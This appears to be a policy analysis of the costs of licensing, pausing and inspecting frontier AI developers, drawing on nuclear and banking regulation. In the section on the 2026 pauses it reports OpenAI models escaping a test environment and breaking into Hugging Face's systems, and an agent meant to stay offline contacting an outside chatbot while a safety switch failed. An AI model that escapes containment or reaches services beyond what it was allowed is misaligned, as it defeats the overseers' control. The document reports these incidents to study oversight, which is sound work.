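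A rule that delayed a model's release would also cost the developer revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, more than 12 times as much as a year earlier. If everything behind that growth had happened 60 days later, revenue for the quarter would have been about a third lower, a loss of nearly $6 billion. That is close to a worst case, since customers would have kept paying for the older models and much of the growth came from new customers rather than new models. The developer would also have saved what it spends on serving the lost sales. Even so, lost revenue could easily be the largest cost of a rule on releases, and it wouldn't appear in any estimate of compliance costs.

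### The pauses of 2026

Both leading American developers stopped work for safety reasons in 2026, and the government cut off access to two models. The companies have published few figures, but enough to compare with the calculations.

OpenAI's stoppages followed an incident in July, when its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had taken a lot of engineering work and had caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research". Safety research was among the first work to move to the new, secured systems, so it was delayed less.

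On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be working offline reached an outside chatbot and sent it 18 requests for help. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic safety switch failed and that staff stopped the test by hand two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and checked the fix by attacking the system again. The pause ended on 1 October.

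Eleven days of research and development at OpenAI's 2025 rate of spending would come to about $580 million. Its spending has grown since, but the pause covered only its most capable models, and staff could do other work. Further expenses and delays came afterwards. The company now trains these models without internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, and it used a vast amount of computing on AI agents that searched its training systems for weaknesses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow the release of models.

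Anthropic's delay was longer and less sudden. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called this "very substantial" (reproduced in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). If the whole development budget had been wasted during those six weeks, the delay would have cost about $3.8 billion. But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects it to make up for some of the delay, though by no means all, according to *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026).

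Another estimate of the cost of delay counts only the chips reserved for the training run. A run of 10^26 operations that cost $140 million and lasted three months would use about $1.5 million of computing a day, so leaving those chips idle for six weeks would cost about $65 million. The figure could be higher for the next model, which may well need a larger run.

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. At the company's average staff cost, 100 people cost about $130 million a year. They are still working, so the loss is the work they would have done on the next model.

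Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway, but adds that investors clearly did not treat six weeks as a heavy cost. Its main complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, so outsiders cannot check how long the delay was. It also notes that the company kept launching products throughout the autumn. An earlier delay may have hurt Anthropic more. According to the same post, Amodei wrote in October that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably used up a good part of a lead of several months.

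The government imposed only one of these interruptions. Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June because of American export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The models were finished, so the order mainly threatened sales. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of the year. Losing all of it for 19 days would have cost $1.7 billion, but the two models accounted for only part of that revenue. Access returned on the first day of the quarter in which revenue reached $17 billion, so growth soon hid any loss.

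### From days of waiting to days of progress

Delaying the start of one run may barely delay what a developer eventually builds. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate uses a model of how AI could speed up its own development, made by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the postponement. Research continues during the delay, so the run starts later but with better methods. At $33 billion a year, two to three extra days of development would cost $180 million to $270 million.

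A waiting period that applies to every new model has a much larger effect. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from very wide ranges, and Lifland assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, which is stricter than Amodei's proposal.

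*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) covers a later milestone, artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Gould and Bostock found that a 14-day wait would delay ASI by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Their result agrees with Lifland's but isn't independent support, because they used the same model he did.

In both analyses, the final delay can be longer than the waiting period, because each new model helps build the next one. Holding back a model also delays its successor, which then has a waiting period of its own. At Anthropic's September spending rate, 126 more days of development would cost about $11 billion. That delay would multiply the cost of reaching superintelligence by 1.17 if it would otherwise have taken two years, and by 1.07 if it would have taken five. The figures are reassuring for someone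 worried about cost, though they disappoint Lifland, and Gould and Bostock, who hoped that waiting periods would delay development for longer.

### Nuclear construction

None of these interruptions threatened to make a developer give up. American nuclear plants are the standard example of projects that became unaffordable under regulation. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2008 that plants begun between 1966 and 1977 had on average cost about three times their builders' estimates, excluding interest.

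Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst, compared 46 reactors in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981). He found that the cost per unit of capacity, excluding inflation and interest, rose by 142% between reactors finished at the end of 1971 and those finished at the end of 1978. The cost for coal plants rose by 68% over the same years. Komanoff blamed new safety requirements for most of the nuclear increase, but thought regulators had good reason to impose them, because each new reactor gave regulators more chances to discover hazards.

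Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that constantly tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, even after adjusting for inflation. Between the early and late 1970s, the amount of steel needed for a plant of the same output rose by 41%, concrete by 27% and piping by 50%. The time from breaking ground to testing the reactor grew from 42 months in 1967 to 70 months in 1980, and the time before ground-breaking more than tripled.

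Longer construction raises a plant's cost because its owners pay interest on money that earns nothing until the plant runs. At a 10% rate, with spending spread evenly over construction, interest adds 28% to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and 67% to the cost of one that takes ten.

Other researchers doubt that regulation explains so much. Cohen reached his factor of four largely by taking out inflation and attributing the rest to the rules, so his figure also includes the cost of bad management. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues went through the costs item by item in a 2020 paper in *Joule* and found that "soft" costs, such as engineering services and the supervision of workers, made up over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained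 only part of that increase. They also cite a survey from the period in which construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked tools or materials or were in another crew's way. Losing 75% of working hours multiplies labour costs by four, and managers caused most of that loss.

Still, an item-by-item account can't fully separate the two causes. If a new rule makes engineers redraw a cooling system, their hours count as engineering services, and the time the crew spends waiting for the drawings counts as poor management.

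Jessica Lovering and colleagues reported in *Energy Policy* in 2016 that the cost of building reactors in the United States had roughly tripled among those finished before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, so the rules that followed the accident can't have started the rise. In South Korea, which built the same designs repeatedly, costs fell. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues objected that the comparison excluded interest, which is much of the cost of delay, and that nobody had audited the Korean figures.

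The newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, went through a licensing system meant to settle the design before construction. They opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost around $35 billion instead of the original estimate of $14 billion. A 2009 rule on aircraft impacts had forced changes to the design, but the builders also started before they had finished the detailed drawings and received faulty prefabricated sections, and their main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. Changing rules were probably a major cause of the growth in nuclear costs, though nobody seems to have established their exact share.

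### Fixed waits, open-ended reviews and changing rules

Nuclear builders suffered most from uncertainty about when a review would end and whether the rules would stay the same. A fixed wait is much easier to manage. A developer that knows it must wait 60 days can plan other work for its designers and chips, which reduces the cost to the few per cent worked out above. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, argues in Fortune (2026) that safety calls for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Predictable pacing would also cost developers less.

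A developer in an open-ended review doesn't know how long to reassign people for, or whether to give up computing that it may need back next week. Seabrook, a nuclear plant in New Hampshire, is an extreme case. Its owners finished the reactor in 1986, but neighbouring Massachusetts refused to help plan an evacuation, and the plant didn't get a full licence until 1990. The main owner went bankrupt in 1988, while the plant was still waiting. At 10% interest, a wait that long adds about 40% to the cost of a finished plant.

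OpenAI's September pause was also open-ended, since it depended on fixing a fault, but the company was judging its own work and took 11 days. An outside authority has less reason to hurry, so legislators can set it a deadline. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees in return for a promise of timely decisions, and the agency now aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months of accepting them for review. A deadline works only if the authority has enough staff to meet it and may refuse an application that it can't assess in time. Anthropic's draft bill would instead limit the risk of delay by allowing only a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model, and only over an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. That would protect developers from long suspensions, but inspectors couldn't stop a project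 merely because they had doubts.

When rules change midway through a project, the developer may have to redo work it has already paid for. If a project is 60% complete and a new rule means redoing a third of what exists, the cost rises by 20%. The same rule costs far less if it is set before the project starts. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to check for draughts. The NRC later required plants to separate and protect the cables of their backup systems, which is simple at the design stage but very expensive once the concrete has been poured.

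AI developers will probably face changing rules, because regulators will want to use better tests as they appear. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, the regulator would list the requirements for release while the model was already training, so the developer would start training without knowing them. But redoing the work would cost an AI developer much less than a reactor owner. A model takes months to train, whereas a reactor takes a decade to build. Repeating a final run of 10^26 operations would add about $140 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's annual development spending at its early 2026 pace. The developer would also lose the weeks or months that the second run took. A new rule would be far more expensive if it banned a training method that the company had spent years of research building on, because repeating the final run would not be enough to comply.

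## The supply of qualified inspectors, and how far AI can replace them

Developers could afford many inspectors, since one for every ten designers would add only about 3% to Anthropic's development costs. But few people outside the companies can evaluate a frontier model, so a regulator that wanted that ratio would run out of candidates long before the cost became unaffordable.

### How many inspectors exist, and how many a law would need

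*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, estimates that roughly five companies would have to hire a licensed verifier. If each had about 5,300 employees, as Anthropic does, and every employee counted as a designer, there would be 26,500 people to inspect.

The British government's AI Security Institute, one of the largest groups of outside evaluators, has more than 100 technical staff. In an August 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, it calls itself the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world. METR, the nonprofit that studied Anthropic's progress, has between 51 and 200 staff, according to the job site Simplify.

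Budgets give a rough idea of the size of two other groups. Scott Alexander puts the budget of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, at $15 million a year, which would pay for fewer than 40 people at $400,000 each. The US government's testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That would pay for 40 people at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing.

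Together the four groups have perhaps 230 to 380 people, including some managers and office staff. The table takes 300 as a round figure.

| Inspection ratio | Inspectors for five companies | Compared with 300 evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per company, as at large banks | 100 | One-third |
| 1 per 100 employees | 265 | Nine-tenths |
| 1 per 22–35, as for all NRC reactor safety staff | 760–1,200 | 2.5 to 4 times |
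| 1 per 10 | 2,650 | 9 times |
| 1 per 1 | 26,500 | 88 times |

A country could staff bank-style teams from the existing pool, though it would have to take people away from other work. If the pool doubled every year, it could supply one inspector per ten employees after a little over three years, and one per employee after six and a half.

The pool of inspectors can grow without hiring anyone away from the developers. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes hiring researchers out of leading PhD programmes and giving permanent jobs to contractors. Many inspection tasks need a security engineer or an experienced auditor more than someone who has trained a large model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* predicts that licensing will attract insurance veterans, staff of government AI institutes, and engineers who have left AI companies.

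A few skilled people can also find many faults. In March 2026 METR reported that one employee had found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. At that pace, one person could do about 15 such exercises a year. But an inspector under Hibbard's licence would have to do something closer to showing that a design has no faults, which is harder than finding one.

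If all 2,650 inspectors came from the five companies instead, they would make up a tenth of the workforce. The developers would lose designers as well as pay for inspectors, and the multiplier doesn't include that loss. Many of the best candidates would be safety researchers, so the companies' own checking could get worse.

### The pay gap

The average Anthropic employee costs about $1.3 million a year, nearly two-thirds of it in shares. The maximum on the main pay scale for American federal employees was $195,200 in 2025. Most jobs advertised at the British institute that year paid between £65,000 and £145,000 (about $190,000). The average Anthropic employee therefore costs more than six times as much as an official at the top of either range, but only a little more than twice as much if shares are excluded.

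A government could match the cash pay that AI companies offer, but not the shares. In 1989, Congress let the main bank regulators set their own pay. Paying 100 AI inspectors $450,000 each would cost $45 million a year.

Some people accept the lower pay anyway. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that former OpenAI and Google employees staff the British institute. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. The institute offers its staff direct access to ministers and to unreleased models, which few other employers can offer.

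The American centre has had more trouble keeping people. The Associated Press reports that its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026 and a replacement resigned a few months later. The centre has had no permanent head since, other staff have left, and it has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Higher salaries would help it keep staff, as would stable jobs with a clear purpose.

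### From shortage to queue

When a developer needs permission to proceed, a shortage of reviewers becomes a queue. Suppose a team takes 30 days on average to review a model, and models arrive at unpredictable times. If u is the share of time that the team is busy, the average wait before a review starts is:

wait = 30 days × u / (1 − u)

A developer waits 30 days for a team that is busy half the time, 120 days for one that is busy 80% of the time, and 270 days for one that is busy 90% of the time. If every review took the same time, the waits would be half as long. If reviews come in faster than the team can finish them, the queue keeps growing.

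Losing a few staff can therefore cause long delays. If a nine-person team is busy 80% of the time and a developer hires one of its members, the remaining eight are busy 90% of the time and the average wait rises from 120 days to about 300. To keep waits short, a regulator has to employ more reviewers than it needs on an ordinary day. The extra reviewers would cost little compared with what a developer loses while it waits, but a regulator that can't fill its existing posts won't have any to spare.

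American environmental reviews are cheap but take years. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, cites a 2014 estimate that an environmental impact statement took 1,675 days on average and cost between $250,000 and $2 million.

The effect of a shortage also depends on what happens when the review deadline passes. *Certified Safe* recounts that the 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to block a new drug, after which the company could sell it. In 1960 the agency gave the application for thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer in her first month on the job. She kept asking for more data, which restarted the 60 days each time, and the drug never reached the American market. Congress extended the limit to 180 days in 1962. Under a rule like the 1938 one, an understaffed AI regulator would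 not delay developers, but it would let through models it had not examined.

### How the FRONTIER Act deals with a shortage

Under the FRONTIER Act, inspectors would work for private employers, which can pay higher salaries than a government department. In the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), Trahan's office defended the June draft by arguing that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same technology as the laboratories.

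The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to write the licensing rules. An applicant to become a verifier must describe its methods and its staff's technical qualifications. A verifier may subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists but remains responsible for their work, so several verifiers could share one expert in, say, biological weapons.

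The largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the under secretary first licensed one able to take a client. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on how many verifiers were licensed, whether they could meet demand, what kept new ones from entering the market and how independent they were.

This only partly protects developers from a duty that nobody can help them fulfil. The deadline starts running for all five companies once there is one verifier, even if it has room for only one client. A developer that still had no verifier a year later would face a fine of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, about 1% of Anthropic's development spending at its September 2026 rate. It could still train and release models, because the verification duty doesn't require a verifier's approval for either. The MONITOR Act does require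 approval before release, so under it the same shortage would delay the release.

If no organisation qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin, and the public would bear the risk of the shortage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that this is a real possibility. It notes, about a separate blueprint for federal rules, that certified assessors and many of the methods they would use do not exist yet and would probably take several years to develop.

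The under secretary also needs experts to decide whether a verifier's plan is good enough. Outside panels could advise on licences, but the post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does little to set up the office that would run the scheme. Licensing private verifiers lets a government hire fewer experts, but officials must still make some of the hardest judgements.

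### Few companies and few projects

*Certified Safe* gives a reason to expect that a regulator could cope with the workload. Reaching dangerous capabilities takes such large investments that only a small number of models would need certification.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose five companies each submit four models a year, and each review takes five people three months. The 20 reviews would need 25 full-time reviewers, or about 36 if the regulator wanted them busy only 70% of the time. That is about an eighth of the existing pool. A licensing authority could therefore be quite small if it reviewed each model once, but it would need a new profession of inspectors to follow every design decision.

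Cheaper computing could increase the number of models to review. Developers also keep changing models after release, and each significant change might need another review. *Certified Safe* lists keeping regulatory overhead low as one of the five main challenges for its scheme.

Accidents also strain a small staff. When a poisonous medicine began killing people in 1937, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover 633 shipments. If one developer lost control of a model, a regulator with 36 reviewers might have to assign most of them to the accident, which would delay every other company's application.

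### Inspectors who depend on the inspected

Demand for inspectors is low because there are only five developers, but this also makes a private verifier dependent on its clients. Even if one firm verified all five, each developer would provide about a fifth of the firm's income from this work, and the share would be higher with several verifiers.

Bank regulation shows how relying on fees from inspected firms can weaken enforcement. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks, relied on fees from the banks it supervised, and some lenders could choose it over another regulator. A Senate investigation found in 2011 that one bank, Washington Mutual, had supplied 12–15% of the agency's revenue. Examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies there over five years, but the agency did not make the bank correct them before the bank failed in 2008. Congress abolished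 the agency in 2010.

Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. If a model they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, they would lose their licence unless they had reported the weakness and the developer had ignored their advice. That threat would matter a great deal, because the bill also makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct. But developers would still choose their own verifiers. A government could avoid this by assigning verifiers to companies and collecting the fees itself, as the NRC does for its inspectors.

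METR avoids some dependence on AI companies by taking no money from them and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It still uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. According to the Associated Press, companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to give verifiers access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and verifiers would have to report any significant limits on that access.

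Inspectors' personal ties to AI companies are hard to regulate. Most experts on frontier models learned their skills at the companies they would inspect, and many could go back for several times the pay. This can lead to what researchers call capture, where an inspector treats a future employer gently or comes to share its view of what is reasonable.

In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine why it had missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. Beim's report described supervisors who deferred to the banks, and quoted one who had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up. The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, and fired her seven months later. Segarra said she was fired for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest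 policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whose account was true.

Statistical studies give less reason to blame leniency on the prospect of a job at a bank. David Lucca and colleagues found in 2014 that more people moved from regulators to banks when enforcement was strict. The opposite would be more likely if banks mainly rewarded leniency. Strict enforcement seems to make knowledge of the rules more valuable. In a study the same year, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compared federal and state supervisors who take turns examining the same banks. The federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often. Agarwal and colleagues attributed the gap partly to the states' concern for local economies and partly to differences in resources, and found no sign that the hope of a job in banking explained it.

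Peter Wills lists several remedies that bank regulators use, and some would work better than others for AI:

- **Rotation.** Moving supervisors at least every five years brings fresh eyes. With five developers, though, an inspector would carry one company's secrets to a direct competitor.
- **Cooling-off periods.** American law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they supervised for a year after leaving. A similar rule for AI would make a job that already pays less even harder to fill.
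- **Comparisons between companies.** A team that examines how all five developers test for the same danger is less likely to accept one company's habits as normal. This needs no extra staff if it replaces some of the work at individual companies.
- **Overlapping supervisors.** Agarwal's results suggest that a second agency catches what the first one tolerates, but it needs experts of its own.

The strictest remedy, a ban on hiring from AI companies, would exclude most of the people who can do the work. A less strict one would make former employees sell their shares. American tax law lets federal officials postpone the tax on such sales, but employees of a private verifier would have to pay it at once.

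### Automated compliance

If qualified inspectors are scarce, AI systems could do part of the work. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI progress will lower the cost of AI regulation, because future systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply and with little human help. Its two authors generally take opposite sides on how strictly governments should regulate AI.

The paper predicts that AI will run safety tests, attack other models to find flaws, help secure them against theft, watch for incidents, write reports and answer regulators' questions. Some costs and delays would remain because data centres need physical security, certain tests need human participants, and AI cannot shorten waiting periods set by law.

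The central proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause that brings a rule into force only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. The paper's example is a law against exporting models that would make it at least 50% more likely that an untrained person could engineer a pathogen. Finding out whether a model does this currently takes a lot of expert time. The law would therefore start a month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test existed which:

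- wrongly flagged no more than 1% of harmless models and missed no more than 1% of dangerous ones
- cost no more than $10,000 per model and was available to every company on fair terms
- produced a summary that a person could easily check

A trigger would cap compliance costs for companies of all sizes, whereas a spending threshold exempts only small ones. It would also give software firms reason to expect a market. The paper suggests that companies using an approved tool properly might face fewer inspections, which would free inspectors to work elsewhere.

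The 1% limit on missed models would be very hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a tool met it, officials would have to try the tool on about 300 models known to be dangerous and see it catch every one. They could create these examples by retraining a few models in many ways, but a tool that caught all of them might still miss a new design. The paper admits that measuring such tools would be difficult. The rule would be delayed until the tools were good enough, and the paper also admits that a trigger could bring it into force too late if dangerous abilities arrived before the tools to detect them.

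AI may lower developers' compliance costs without saving inspectors any time. If a 500-page safety report costs almost nothing to write, developers may submit more of them, and inspectors will have to judge whether the arguments are sound.

### Whether AI can judge safety work

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this kind of judgement by asking AI models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, and the researchers estimated that humans would do so 77% of the time.

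With 92 pairs, random guessing would reach 60% about one time in 25, and this was the best result among several models. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one scored below it. The test is only indirect evidence about inspection, since choosing a promising research proposal differs from deciding whether a finished safety plan is adequate. But both tasks require judging an argument that can't be checked against a known answer.

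If each inspector matches the human score of 77% and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three would be right 87% of the time, but would need three times the staff. Using three copies of a model would improve accuracy much less, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

AI is more useful when inspectors have a lot to read and know what to look for. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to test AI agents, told the Associated Press that checking only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way. An inspector has to look at every step. No human team could do this for thousands of agents, but software can search the records and pass suspicious cases to a person.

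| Task | What AI can do now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety tests | Run them and record the results | Decide whether they test the right things |
| Code and agent records | Search for known warning signs | Investigate alerts and sample what the search passed over |
| Attacks on a model | Try many variations quickly | Think of new kinds of attack |
| Reports | Draft them and check for gaps | Verify and sign them |
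| Interviews and site visits | Prepare questions and compare answers | Carry them out |
| Verdict on a design or safety plan | Summarise the arguments | Decide |

The FRONTIER Act would keep people responsible however much AI is used, since a senior member of the verifier's staff would have to sign each assessment and certify that it leaves out nothing important.

Automated inspection brings back the problem of independence, because the companies under inspection make the most capable AI systems. An inspector who used Claude to examine Anthropic would be relying on Anthropic's product to find Anthropic's mistakes. Using a competitor's model would avoid this, but Anthropic would have to give that model access to its secrets. A regulator could instead run an openly available model on its own computers, but that model would be less capable.

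Automation also replaces wages with computing costs. In July 2026, the British institute warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A regulator that saved money on staff might spend it on longer tests.

Even so, automation could ease the shortage of inspectors far more than it would reduce their cost. At one inspector per ten employees, the five companies would need 2,650 inspectors. If AI took over 80% of the hours, 530 would be enough, which is less than twice the present pool. The saving in wages would be under 3% of development costs. But inspectors would spend most of the remaining hours investigating odd results and deciding whether a safety argument holds. Those decisions need the experienced researchers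 whom developers most want to keep, whereas a newly trained auditor could do much of the work that AI would take over.

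## When a cost makes a project infeasible

Critics who call a project infeasible under licensing and inspection may mean any of the following:

- nobody could carry out the project under the rule, whatever they paid
- the developer could not raise the money
- the developer could raise the money but would not expect to earn it back
- the project would still pay, but less than before

Assigning one full-time inspector to each designer is impossible today, because the five leading companies would need 26,500 inspectors and only about 300 people do similar work. A developer whose profit margin falls from 20% to 15% may object, but it has no reason to stop unless its investors can earn more elsewhere. Critics who object to the cost itself have to show that developers couldn't finance inspected projects or would lose money on them.

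### Large costs and binding constraints

A constraint is binding if relaxing it would change what somebody does. Suppose a developer has $10 billion for the year, spends $2 billion on staff, and can find only $6 billion worth of chips to rent. Inspectors costing $1.5 billion would take 15% of its budget and reduce its profit, but it could pay them from the $2 billion left over and train the same model with the same people and chips. Suppose the inspectors also wanted 2% of the chips to repeat tests. That computing is worth only $120 million, but the developer would have to train a smaller model or run fewer experiments, because the supply of chips is its binding constraint.

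Anthropic was short of chips but not money in 2026, when it bought $5 billion of short-term computing. It normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the company's servers could not keep up with demand, so paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. At the end of September it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

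The Information takes the opposite view, that the main bottleneck is capital rather than computing. It says this when introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which buy chips and rent them out. Both views can be right, because a cloud company has to find the money before it can build, while a rich developer has to wait for someone to finish building. Inspectors' wages would therefore probably not limit what Anthropic can do, but the computing inspectors use might.

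### The break-even multiplier

The break-even multiplier is a project's expected return divided by its cost. A project that costs $10 billion and is expected to return $13 billion has a break-even multiplier of 1.3. Employing one inspector for every ten designers would multiply the cost by 1.03 and reduce the expected profit from $3 billion to $2.7 billion. With one inspector for every designer, the multiplier would be 1.35, and the project would be expected to lose $500 million.

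Anthropic's accounts allow a first estimate of the ratio of revenue to cost. In the second quarter of 2026, the company had revenue of $11.56 billion and an operating profit of $974 million, according to Financial Express, which gives a ratio of 1.09. In the third quarter it made an operating loss, and the ratio was 0.97. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* gives adjusted operating margins of about 19% and 15% for the two quarters, which imply ratios of 1.23 and 1.18. The unadjusted third-quarter result includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, which has little to do with building models.

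A 15% margin on the third quarter's revenue is about $2.5 billion. Paying for one inspector per employee, at the same cost per head, would have used $1.7 billion of that. Doubling the cost of development would have added about $8.2 billion in expenses and caused a large loss.

But revenue in one quarter is a poor measure of what development will earn, because most of the spending goes on models that customers can't yet buy. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $4.5 billion, a ratio of revenue to spending of 0.46. Two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, had ratios of 0.17 and 0.09 in the parts of 2025 that their listing documents cover. Judged by these ratios, all three companies' projects would have been infeasible, but investors funded them. By mid-2026, Anthropic's ratio was above 1.

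Share prices give a better idea of expected returns, since investors are paying for future profits. Anthropic's stock market listing in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting share options and similar awards, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). About $240 billion of that was cash, including the money it had just raised. The remaining $1.26 trillion is what investors thought its future income was worth beyond its future costs. If those costs are worth K trillion dollars today, the break-even multiplier is:

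1 + 1.26 / K

If K is the $895 billion that Anthropic has already committed, almost all of it for computing, the break-even multiplier is 2.4. That figure is too high, because the commitments leave out wages and any computing the company has yet to order. K would have to reach $3.6 trillion, or about 50 years of costs at the third quarter's pace, before a multiplier of 1.35 on every cost wiped out the expected profit. Anthropic could spend that much far sooner, because its costs are rising fast. But an inspection rule would raise only the cost of development, so the real margin is wider than this calculation suggests.

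Investors' estimates are also very unstable. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November. At the company's current staff costs, the difference of at least $700 billion would pay for one inspector per employee for about a century. The uncertainty about whether frontier AI will be profitable therefore involves much more money than inspecting it would.

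The multiplier also depends on when a rule arrives. If the developer in the first example has already spent $6 billion of its $10 billion, it can save only the other $4 billion by stopping. The $13 billion return is 3.25 times that, so finishing would be rational even if a rule tripled the remaining cost. The developer would then lose money overall, and it could run out of cash before the return came in. Anthropic owes about $70 billion of its commitments within 12 months, whether or not a regulator lets it train its next model.

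### The comparison with past growth

Supporters of oversight can point out that developers have already absorbed much larger increases in cost than oversight would impose. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated the cost of 41 training runs, counting energy and a share of the chips' price. It found that the cost of frontier runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. *Trends in AI* (2026), which the research group Epoch AI updated in November, now puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year.

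If costs grow g-fold a year, a cost multiplier of M equals this many months of growth:

12 × ln M / ln g

The table applies the formula to the multipliers from earlier calculations for Anthropic's development spending.

| Oversight | Cost multiplier | At 2.4-fold a year | At 3.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork, 20 supervisors, and tests using 1% of computing | 1.008 | 3 days | 2 days |
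| 1 inspector per 10 designers | 1.03 | 12 days | 9 days |
| 1 inspector per designer | 1.35 | 4 months | 3 months |
| 1 inspector per designer, 10% friction, computing waits | 1.50 | 5½ months | 4 months |
| Any rule that doubles the cost | 2 | 9½ months | 6½ months |
| 45 inspectors per engineer | 17 | 39 months | 27 months |

Other measures of spending show a similar trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading machines grew only 1.9-fold a year, partly because developers now use the same machine for longer training runs. At that rate, the cost doubles in 13 months. Company budgets have grown faster. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly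 three times its 2025 budget.

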